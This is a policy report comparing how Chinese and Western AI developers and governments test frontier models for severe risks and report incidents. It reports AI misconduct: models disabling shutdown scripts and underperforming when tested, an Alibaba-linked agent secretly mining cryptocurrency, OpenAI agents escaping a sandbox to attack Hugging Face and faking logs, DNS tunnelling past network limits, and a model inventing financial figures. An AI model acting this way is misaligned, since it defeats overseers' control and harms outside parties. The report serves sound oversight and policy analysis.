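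A better test would follow the same companies over time. DeepSeek and MiniMax have both released open-weight models, so researchers can run versions from before and after June 2026 on their own computers, without either company's filter. MiniMax has no state holding on record, so it would serve as the comparison. Suppose DeepSeek's rate of refused or steered answers rose from 40% to 55%, while MiniMax's rose from 40% to 52%. The 12-point rise in both would suggest regulation or some other common cause, and the remaining 3 points would suggest something particular to DeepSeek. Those 3 points could still come from the changes in V4.1 Flash's training rather than from the new shareholder. Researchers would need to test several releases from each company, with questions in both languages, before giving much weight to such a small difference.

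## Testing for severe risks in China and the West

A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown may still be able to break into a company's network. The refusal tests in China's national standard don't measure that ability, so some developers and governments also run dangerous-capability evaluations. No Chinese rule requires these evaluations before a model's release, though several Chinese companies took steps on severe risks in 2026. Some of the most detailed public results on Chinese models' hacking skills come from the American and British governments.

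### How capability tests differ from content tests

A refusal often counts as a success in a content test, but in a capability test it hides what the model could do for someone who found a way around it. Testers therefore try to get the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. They turn off safeguards where they can, give the model tools such as a command line, and let it try many times.

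Cyber tests are the easiest to score, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Nobody can safely ask a model to make a biological weapon, so testers use substitute tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks models open-ended science questions, has them write laboratory protocols and tests whether they can troubleshoot experiments.

Other researchers run human uplift trials, in which one group works with the model and another has only ordinary resources such as web search:

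$$\text{uplift}=\text{success rate with the model}-\text{success rate without it}$$

If 15 of 50 novices complete a harmless stand-in task with Lantern's model and 5 of 50 do so without it, the uplift is 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points. These trials still have no settled method. NIST, the American standards agency, is taking comments on a draft guide to them until February 2027.

Loss of control needs a different kind of test, because a model might be able to copy itself to another computer but never try. Testers put the model in a simulated situation, such as one where it learns that someone is about to shut it down, and watch what it does. The results are hard to trust if the model can detect the test.

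Capability matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone with some skill can train the refusals away once the weights are public.

### What Chinese developers have published

Safety reports have been rare. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

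| Developer | Model | Reported step | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | 81-page system card covering severe risks | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Commissioned test of whether the model could escape human control | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Security reviews, then a staged release of the weights | Vetted partners |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced cyber capabilities | None reported |
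| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | New guardrails; weights kept private | None reported |

According to Thorbecke, Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of severe risks in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The test DeepSeek commissioned covered only one risk, and it was done on V4 Pro rather than the newer V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's published safety tests for R1 had mostly concerned harmful content.

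Moonshot's step is hard to judge because it is a safeguard rather than a test. Kimi's score on the cybersecurity skill index that Franzen cited rose sharply between K3 and K3.1 Pro, which doesn't look like a reduction in skill. Moonshot may have weakened only the skills that attackers need, or the score might have risen further without the change. To settle this, Moonshot would have to publish results from before and after the change.

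Zhipu's caution is the best documented. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, after the model found security flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Zhipu would hold back the weights for about two weeks to run more checks and strengthen safeguards. Only selected partners and verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares this with the access limits OpenAI and Anthropic have used.

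Two weeks gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the model. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that Zhipu acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified the weights afterwards. A partner program for the riskiest functions works only while Zhipu runs the model.

Less information is available about the other developers. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Thorbecke mentions no steps by MiniMax, StepFun or Baidu.

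The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the newest broad ratings in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The "risk assessment" grade covers dangerous-capability evaluations, uplift trials and outside testing.

| Company | Base | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
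| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom and United States | C | C+ |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The reviewers criticized the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving severe risks to the government.

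These grades are somewhat out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the releases of GLM-5.3, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also depend on what a company discloses. Zhipu answered the institute's survey but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so an F could mean that a company runs tests but does not disclose them.

### Chinese frameworks and their legal force

China has people who know how to run these tests. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a risk framework with test results for recent models. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

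For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable level. A developer should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment if its model crosses a yellow line, and should suspend development or deployment if the model crosses a red line. None of the models tested in 2025 crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

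Those results are now too old to be reassuring. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which at first tracked 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stopped improving. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

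The government and industry have produced other documents, but none of them obliges a company to run a dangerous-capability evaluation.

| Document or plan | Who is behind it | Severe risks covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Seven areas, with thresholds | Voluntary |
| Company safety commitments, from 2024 | Developers and an industry alliance | General promises to test models | Voluntary |
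| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | National cybersecurity standards committee, guided by the CAC | Loss of control, autonomous cyberattacks | Guidance |
| Safety benchmark, July 2026 | Research center led by MIIT | None named | In development |
| Life-cycle safety standards, autumn 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Said to include loss of human control | No text or date |

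Voluntary commitments have had limited effect. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counted among the main developments of early 2025. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu signed international commitments that asked each company to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute could find no such framework from Zhipu.

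The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing to an official Chinese position. The standards committee TC260 released the third version on September 14, 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the 2025 version's principle on preventing loss of control and warns that AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement.

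It also describes incidents familiar to Western safety researchers. Some models disabled the script that was meant to shut them down. Others deliberately did worse when they recognized a test, and some broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The framework warns that such behavior makes safety evaluations less reliable. It adds that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that the developer can't then update every copy.

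However, the framework is only guidance. The Carnegie Endowment described the 2025 version as non-binding but thought it might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws. The third version calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", so it would be a weak basis for holding back a model.

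The benchmark announced in July 2026 is less focused on severe risks than its name suggests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the existing national standard, so it probably builds on that standard's list.

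The plans announced in autumn are more ambitious. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, said the government would write safety standards for the full life cycle of AI and legislate on data, computing power and algorithms. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes the protections as among the most comprehensive against AI escaping human control. But there is no text to compare with other countries' rules. It is also unknown whether the standards will be mandatory or, like the current content standard, only recommended.

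Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by "control" as Western researchers do. Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" over AI in a July 2026 speech, his first known mention of such risks specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, an analyst cautioned that "controllable" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That report predates Xi's speech, and official priorities may have changed since.

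### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models. In July 2026, it and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the weights became public. CAISI (2026) describes two tests of hacking ability.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It can earn partial credit for lesser results, such as crashing the program. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

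The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
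| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | Not reported here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not reported here | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached and the code-execution results are better evidence of a gap between Kimi and the leading models. Still, the complete attack shows that a model anyone can now download is able to take over a small, weakly defended network. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had planted a route through it, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

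CAISI also combines results from different benchmarks into one score, scaled so that 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=10^{(s_A-s_B)/400}$$

For example, a model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of 1 to 4. A model with 400 more points would have odds of 10 to 4 and solve about 71%. Kimi K3's combined cyber score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

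The testers found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They did not compare these safeguards with those of American models, which they had turned off to measure the models' full ability. A fair comparison would give the same requests to the public version of every model. American safeguards do block some requests. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models had declined to help.

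CAISI's other evaluations put Chinese models several months behind US models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI ran its own cyber tests of both Chinese models, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated networks.

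CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek to an American government plan to assess foreign AI while securing American leadership. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models were behind on nearly all of them and far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks. They also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

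An eight-month gap is larger than Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models, which might suggest bias. But the forum analysis of open models found a similar lag on private benchmarks, and some of the benchmarks CAISI uses are private. CAISI's results also aren't always favorable to American companies or unfavorable to Chinese ones. It found Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The joint work with UK AISI provides some further assurance, though Britain, as an American ally, is not neutral.

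Focusing on how far Chinese models trail American ones may be misleading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge the Chinese models by what they can do instead. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. An attacker who only needs to get into a poorly defended hospital gains little from a better model, so Kimi K3 could be dangerous enough for that purpose even though American models scored higher.

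### Outside testers at Western companies

The leading Western companies let outsiders see more, but they keep some control over what outsiders can publish. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

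In an early November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main point, though they know evidence is missing because METR disclosed the redaction.

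OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Arrangement | Who does the testing | What the company controls |
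|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organizations | Scope by agreement; redactions; requests for delay |
| DeepSeek's test of V4 Pro | A commissioned third party | Terms not reported |
| Tencent's Hy4 system card | Independent third parties | Terms not reported |

Western companies also publish tests of their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic set a goal for the system to do at least as well as bug bounties, in which outsiders earn rewards for the same work. In October the company reported that, by its own assessment, the system had met this goal.

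Government testers also check frontier models. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and the network had no active defenders. No Chinese government body has published a comparable test of a Chinese frontier model. China's nearest counterpart to UK AISI is a network of existing institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment has studied.

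Controls in the West are not strict, though. The Future of Life Institute gave no company a grade above C+, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that earlier in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. The best access arrangements are only weeks old, and a company that granted access voluntarily could withdraw it.

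### Does political control help or hurt?

One argument is that content duties draw resources away from work on severe risks. A Chinese developer has to satisfy the CAC about a chatbot's political answers before releasing it to the public, but gets no credit for testing whether the model can help build a weapon. A developer with a limited safety budget would therefore spend it on work that a regulator will notice.

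The failing grades for risk assessment and the small number of published safety reports both fit this argument. But Mistral also got an F and ranked below all three Chinese companies overall, although no Chinese regulator checks its political answers. So a company can neglect severe risks even without content rules to distract it. The simplest explanation for both Mistral and the Chinese companies is that testing costs money and nobody required them to do it.

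The required content tests also look too cheap to use up a safety budget, since the minimum samples contain a few thousand questions and answers. Constant filtering and review cost more, but the crowding-out argument can't be tested directly because no developer publishes separate spending figures for political compliance and severe-risk testing.

A shortage of computing power is another possible cause. Chinese AI researchers told contributors to Lawfare that their companies don't have enough to train and run models. But this probably explains little about cyber tests, since ten attempts at The Last Ones use at most a billion tokens, far less than a popular chatbot processes in a day. Uplift trials are harder to afford because they require many participants and expert supervision.

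Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown despite the content rules. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase is weak evidence of what companies do before a release.

The opposite argument is that a state with this much reach could impose strict tests quickly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the existing security assessment as a foundation, since officials already review models before release. They could add a cyber or biological test to the filing process without creating a new agency or persuading companies to cooperate. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao quickly dropped their humanlike characters in 2026, which suggests that companies would comply.

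However, measuring a dangerous capability is much harder than switching off a feature. Officials would need skilled testers, secure equipment and agreed thresholds. They would also have to extend the rules to the release of weights, or a model that failed the new test could still appear on Hugging Face.

Responsibility is also divided in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem, with the CAC, MIIT, the economic planners, the security ministries and the army all involved. Like China, the United States can act quickly. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026.

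Strict testing in China depends on whether officials want it, as well as whether they could impose it. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think its technology and economy are. If they are right, strict tests become more likely when leaders feel that China has caught up, and a new economic or technological setback could delay them. Thorbecke sees reason for optimism, arguing that a party so concerned with control has little incentive to tolerate machines that escape it.

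So far, the state has mainly funded research, issued guidance and announced plans. Official concern may still have influenced companies informally, since Zhipu delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights a month after Reuters reported its talks with officials about overseas access. But the model's hacking ability gave Zhipu its own reason to delay, and American companies had already set an example by restricting access to similar models.

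State shareholders are even harder to connect to these decisions. Tencent published the fullest safety document, and the only special state stake on record there is 1% of a subsidiary with no known link to Tencent's models. DeepSeek commissioned its test of V4 Pro in the same year that a national fund became a shareholder, but no one has reported that the fund asked for the test. State investors could make such tests a condition of the next funding round, and a company preparing to list in Shanghai might then have to disclose that condition.

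## Who learns of an incident: reporting to the state and to the public

When Zhipu's GLM-5.3 found security flaws in the Linux kernel, the company had to decide whom to tell. Linux's maintainers could fix the flaws, but Chinese officials might also expect a report. Chinese law has detailed rules for software flaws and network breaches, but very few for an AI model that escapes its developer's control.

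Whether the authorities know about a failure is also a separate question from whether outsiders can check what happened.

### Three Chinese reporting duties

| | Software flaws (2021) | Cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Illegal AI content (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that provide network products | Companies and other bodies that run networks | Providers of public generative AI services |
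| Trigger | A flaw in a product the company provides | Harm above a threshold, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data | Discovery of illegal content |
| Deadline | Two days | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other companies | No fixed time |
| Recipient | MIIT's vulnerability platform | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure, provincial CAC office for most other companies | The "relevant" authorities |
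| Penalty | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan under the 2021 rules | Penalties under older laws, heavier if concealment leads to serious harm | Penalties under older laws, or a warning, an order to correct or a suspension |
| Who else must be told | Affected users | People whose data leaked, in some cases | Nobody |

*Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarizes the rules that MIIT, the CAC and the police ministry jointly issued on software flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must fix it, tell affected users how to protect themselves, and report it to MIIT within two days. MIIT's platform passes the report to the police ministry's warning center and the national computer emergency team.

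The two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the government still applies, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The guide describes this as a duty of network operators, but Article 7 of the rules places it on product providers. The rules only encourage others who find a flaw to report it.

They also restrict publication. The law firm Garrigues explains that platforms generally can't publish a flaw before a fix exists and need government approval to publish during important events. Another clause bars anyone from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's provider. Zhipu could therefore tell the Linux maintainers what GLM-5.3 had found, but apparently couldn't give the same details to a foreign safety institute that wanted to check the model's abilities.

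The CAC's incident reporting measures have applied since November 1, 2025. *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) explains that they cover both domestic and foreign companies that run networks in China. A leak of more than 1 million people's data triggers a report, as do direct losses above 5 million yuan. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, while an ordinary AI developer would have four. The news item relayed in *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents* (Dissent, 2025) wrongly suggests that the one-hour deadline applies to all network operators.

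These measures mostly organize duties from older laws, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). One of those laws, on personal information, requires a company to notify the people whose data has leaked unless it has effectively prevented any harm. The measures don't require a public announcement. They offer leniency to companies that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which gives companies some reason to report embarrassing failures.

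The AI rules require reporting in fewer cases. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers to report illegal content, and the Measures don't cover research and development. China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the article commits the government to improving risk monitoring and safety oversight, but that commitment doesn't require companies to report incidents.

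Suppose Lantern is testing an unreleased agent, and it breaks out of its test environment and copies a few files from a foreign company's server. The agent has shown no illegal content to the public, and the damage is too small for the incident measures to apply. If the agent escaped through a flaw in one of Lantern's own products, Lantern would have two days to report the flaw. But the report might include little about why the agent used the flaw, which would be the important part for anyone interested in loss of control.

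### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

The best-known dispute over the 2021 rules began less than three months after they took effect. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Apache's volunteers maintain and a huge number of programs use to log their activity. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could use the flaw to take complete control of a vulnerable system.

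| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | The rules on software flaws take effect |
| November 24 | Chen reports the flaw to Apache |
| December 6 | Apache releases a fix |
| December 8 | An anonymous blogger leaks the flaw |
| December 9 | MIIT learns of it from a third party |
| December 22 | Chinese media report MIIT's action against Alibaba Cloud |

MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. The ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership, based on what the company had done to improve. Alibaba Cloud said it had not recognized the flaw's severity early on and had failed to share the information promptly. It promised to handle such reports better.

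Chen had followed normal practice among security researchers, which is to tell the people who can fix a flaw and keep it private until they do. Asia Financial quoted the computer scientist Talia Ringer praising Chen for this. The Chinese rules also require a company to notify the supplier immediately when it finds a flaw in a component its products use. So Alibaba Cloud's mistake, if it made one, was failing to tell MIIT as well.

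Accounts differ on whether Alibaba Cloud had a legal duty to report the Log4j flaw to MIIT. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* describes the duty as covering flaws in a company's own software, and Log4j belonged to Apache. CPO Magazine said Alibaba Cloud had to tell MIIT within two days. The text of the rules fits the first reading more easily, but there is a reasonable argument for the second. Alibaba Cloud's products very probably contained Log4j, so a flaw in Log4j was also a flaw in what it sold. No fine was reported, which might mean that MIIT doubted its legal case or preferred a milder response.

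Reports also differ on whether MIIT wanted to be told first. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, described the offense both as failing to report to the government first and as failing to report immediately. The rules don't give MIIT a right to be told before a product's maker. A company that wanted to avoid the trouble Alibaba Cloud had could therefore tell MIIT and the maker on the same day, even if it thought the report to MIIT was optional. A more nervous company might wait for officials before contacting foreign maintainers, which would delay the fix.

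The larger dispute is over how the state uses the reports. Lawfare says the 2021 rules effectively support the stockpiling of flaws for cyberattacks. If Alibaba Cloud had reported Log4j within two days, MIIT would have known about it ten days before the fix. Officials could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones. MIIT's stated concern was defensive, warning that the flaw could lead to data theft and interrupted services. Officials never received the early report, so the Log4j case doesn't show how they would have used it.

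State ownership played no visible part. MIIT put pressure on Alibaba Cloud by withdrawing a partnership rather than by using a vote or a board seat, and it did so more than a year before a CAC-linked fund bought its 1% stake in another Alibaba subsidiary.

AI developers could now face the same choice much more often because their models find flaws in other people's software. Linux runs on most cloud servers, so Zhipu's position with GLM-5.3 resembled Alibaba Cloud's with Log4j. It is not publicly known whether Zhipu told MIIT what the model had found.

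### Incidents at Chinese AI developers

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and secret access keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which secured the database within about an hour. Wiz then published its findings. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published its own account.

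The million lines of leaked records may have covered fewer than a million people, so this leak might have fallen below the threshold in the later incident measures. The personal information law already applied, but it is unknown whether DeepSeek told the CAC or the affected users. Wiz warned that the database had been easy to find, so other people may have copied the data before Wiz found it. Only DeepSeek's access records could have helped to show whether anyone did.

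DeepSeek was more open about an attack on its service the same week. It announced that large-scale malicious attacks had led it to limit new registrations. People trying to sign up would have noticed the problem anyway, but users whose chats were in the exposed database had no way to know.

In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator said DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. The regulator could investigate because DeepSeek had offered its app in South Korea, where the company then suspended new downloads. This was a privacy violation rather than a breach by hackers, but South Korean users learned of it from their own regulator, not a Chinese one.

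The Chinese incident most relevant to loss of control involved ROME, an agent that a research team connected to Alibaba was training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to the agent. During reinforcement learning, ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either.

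The researchers voluntarily disclosed the incident at the end of 2025, in a short passage within a technical paper's long description of training methods. The passage drew wide attention only in March 2026. Outsiders couldn't examine the server logs, and no Chinese rule clearly required the team to tell a regulator. The case shows that a Chinese developer can publish a serious failure, but not that developers usually do.

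Open weights make some failures easier to check. CrowdStrike could test the code R1 writes on its own computers without DeepSeek's permission, and anyone else can repeat the work. But the weights don't record whether a model tried to escape during training. To learn that, outsiders depend on the developer sharing its logs.

### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

In 2025, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argued that China could show it was serious about safety by adopting binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53. But SB 53 has a gap much like the one in China's rules.

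| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main triggers | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception by a model | Similar to California's | Death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or violation of fundamental rights; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
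| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
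| What the public learns | Anonymized annual summary | Annual report | No automatic publication |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a developer's loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

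Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments limited some reporting triggers to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

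New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours gives officials more time to react, but it applies only to incidents that the law requires to be reported. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws with one that Illinois has since enacted.

The European triggers for reporting are broader. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if no one is hurt. The code's examples include a model copying its own weights to another computer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet both the code and SB 53. The Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer sufficiently powerful models in Europe, even if the weights are open. The EU's AI Office might therefore hear of a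 serious incident at DeepSeek or Moonshot that Chinese users never learn about, though it would struggle to punish a company with few assets in Europe.

### The Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's second pause

The gap in California's law became obvious in the summer of 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of them found a secret message board and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to the test.

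On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It had not killed or injured anyone. The deception trigger fits better, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and a cybersecurity test isn't designed to produce that behavior. But that trigger also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state probably concluded that the hack didn't meet this requirement, though another official might have disagreed.

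OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. On August 21 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The extension would apply when a model's conduct could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not ROME's cryptocurrency mining, because that agent was misusing its own developer's processors.

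*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise argues that California needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on officials to verify what the companies say, and officials can't check incidents they never hear about.

In September OpenAI set up a voluntary disclosure process that lets any employee flag a case, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication further.

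OpenAI published six incidents with the announcement. In one, a model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's exposed access keys, failed to find the earnings data it was looking for, and made up the figures. In another, agents shared a workbook by uploading it to public websites, despite instructions to use only local files. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, so OpenAI may have taken months to notice it.

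An incident soon tested the process. On September 20, an agent without permission to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The agent sent questions to a public chatbot by hiding them in its requests to the resolver. Five days later, OpenAI published a technical report (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company admitted that its network restrictions had a gap and stopped training its most advanced models.

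The pause lasted until October 1 and also covered evaluating those models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Five days is fast, and the report gave enough technical detail for other developers to check their own systems for the same gap. But OpenAI decided what counted as part of the incident. Transluce, an AI research organization, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered questions about this when Kahn wrote.

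### What outsiders can check

| Incident | Duty to tell an authority | Who made it public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j flaw, 2021 | Disputed | An anonymous blogger | The flaw itself, because the code is public |
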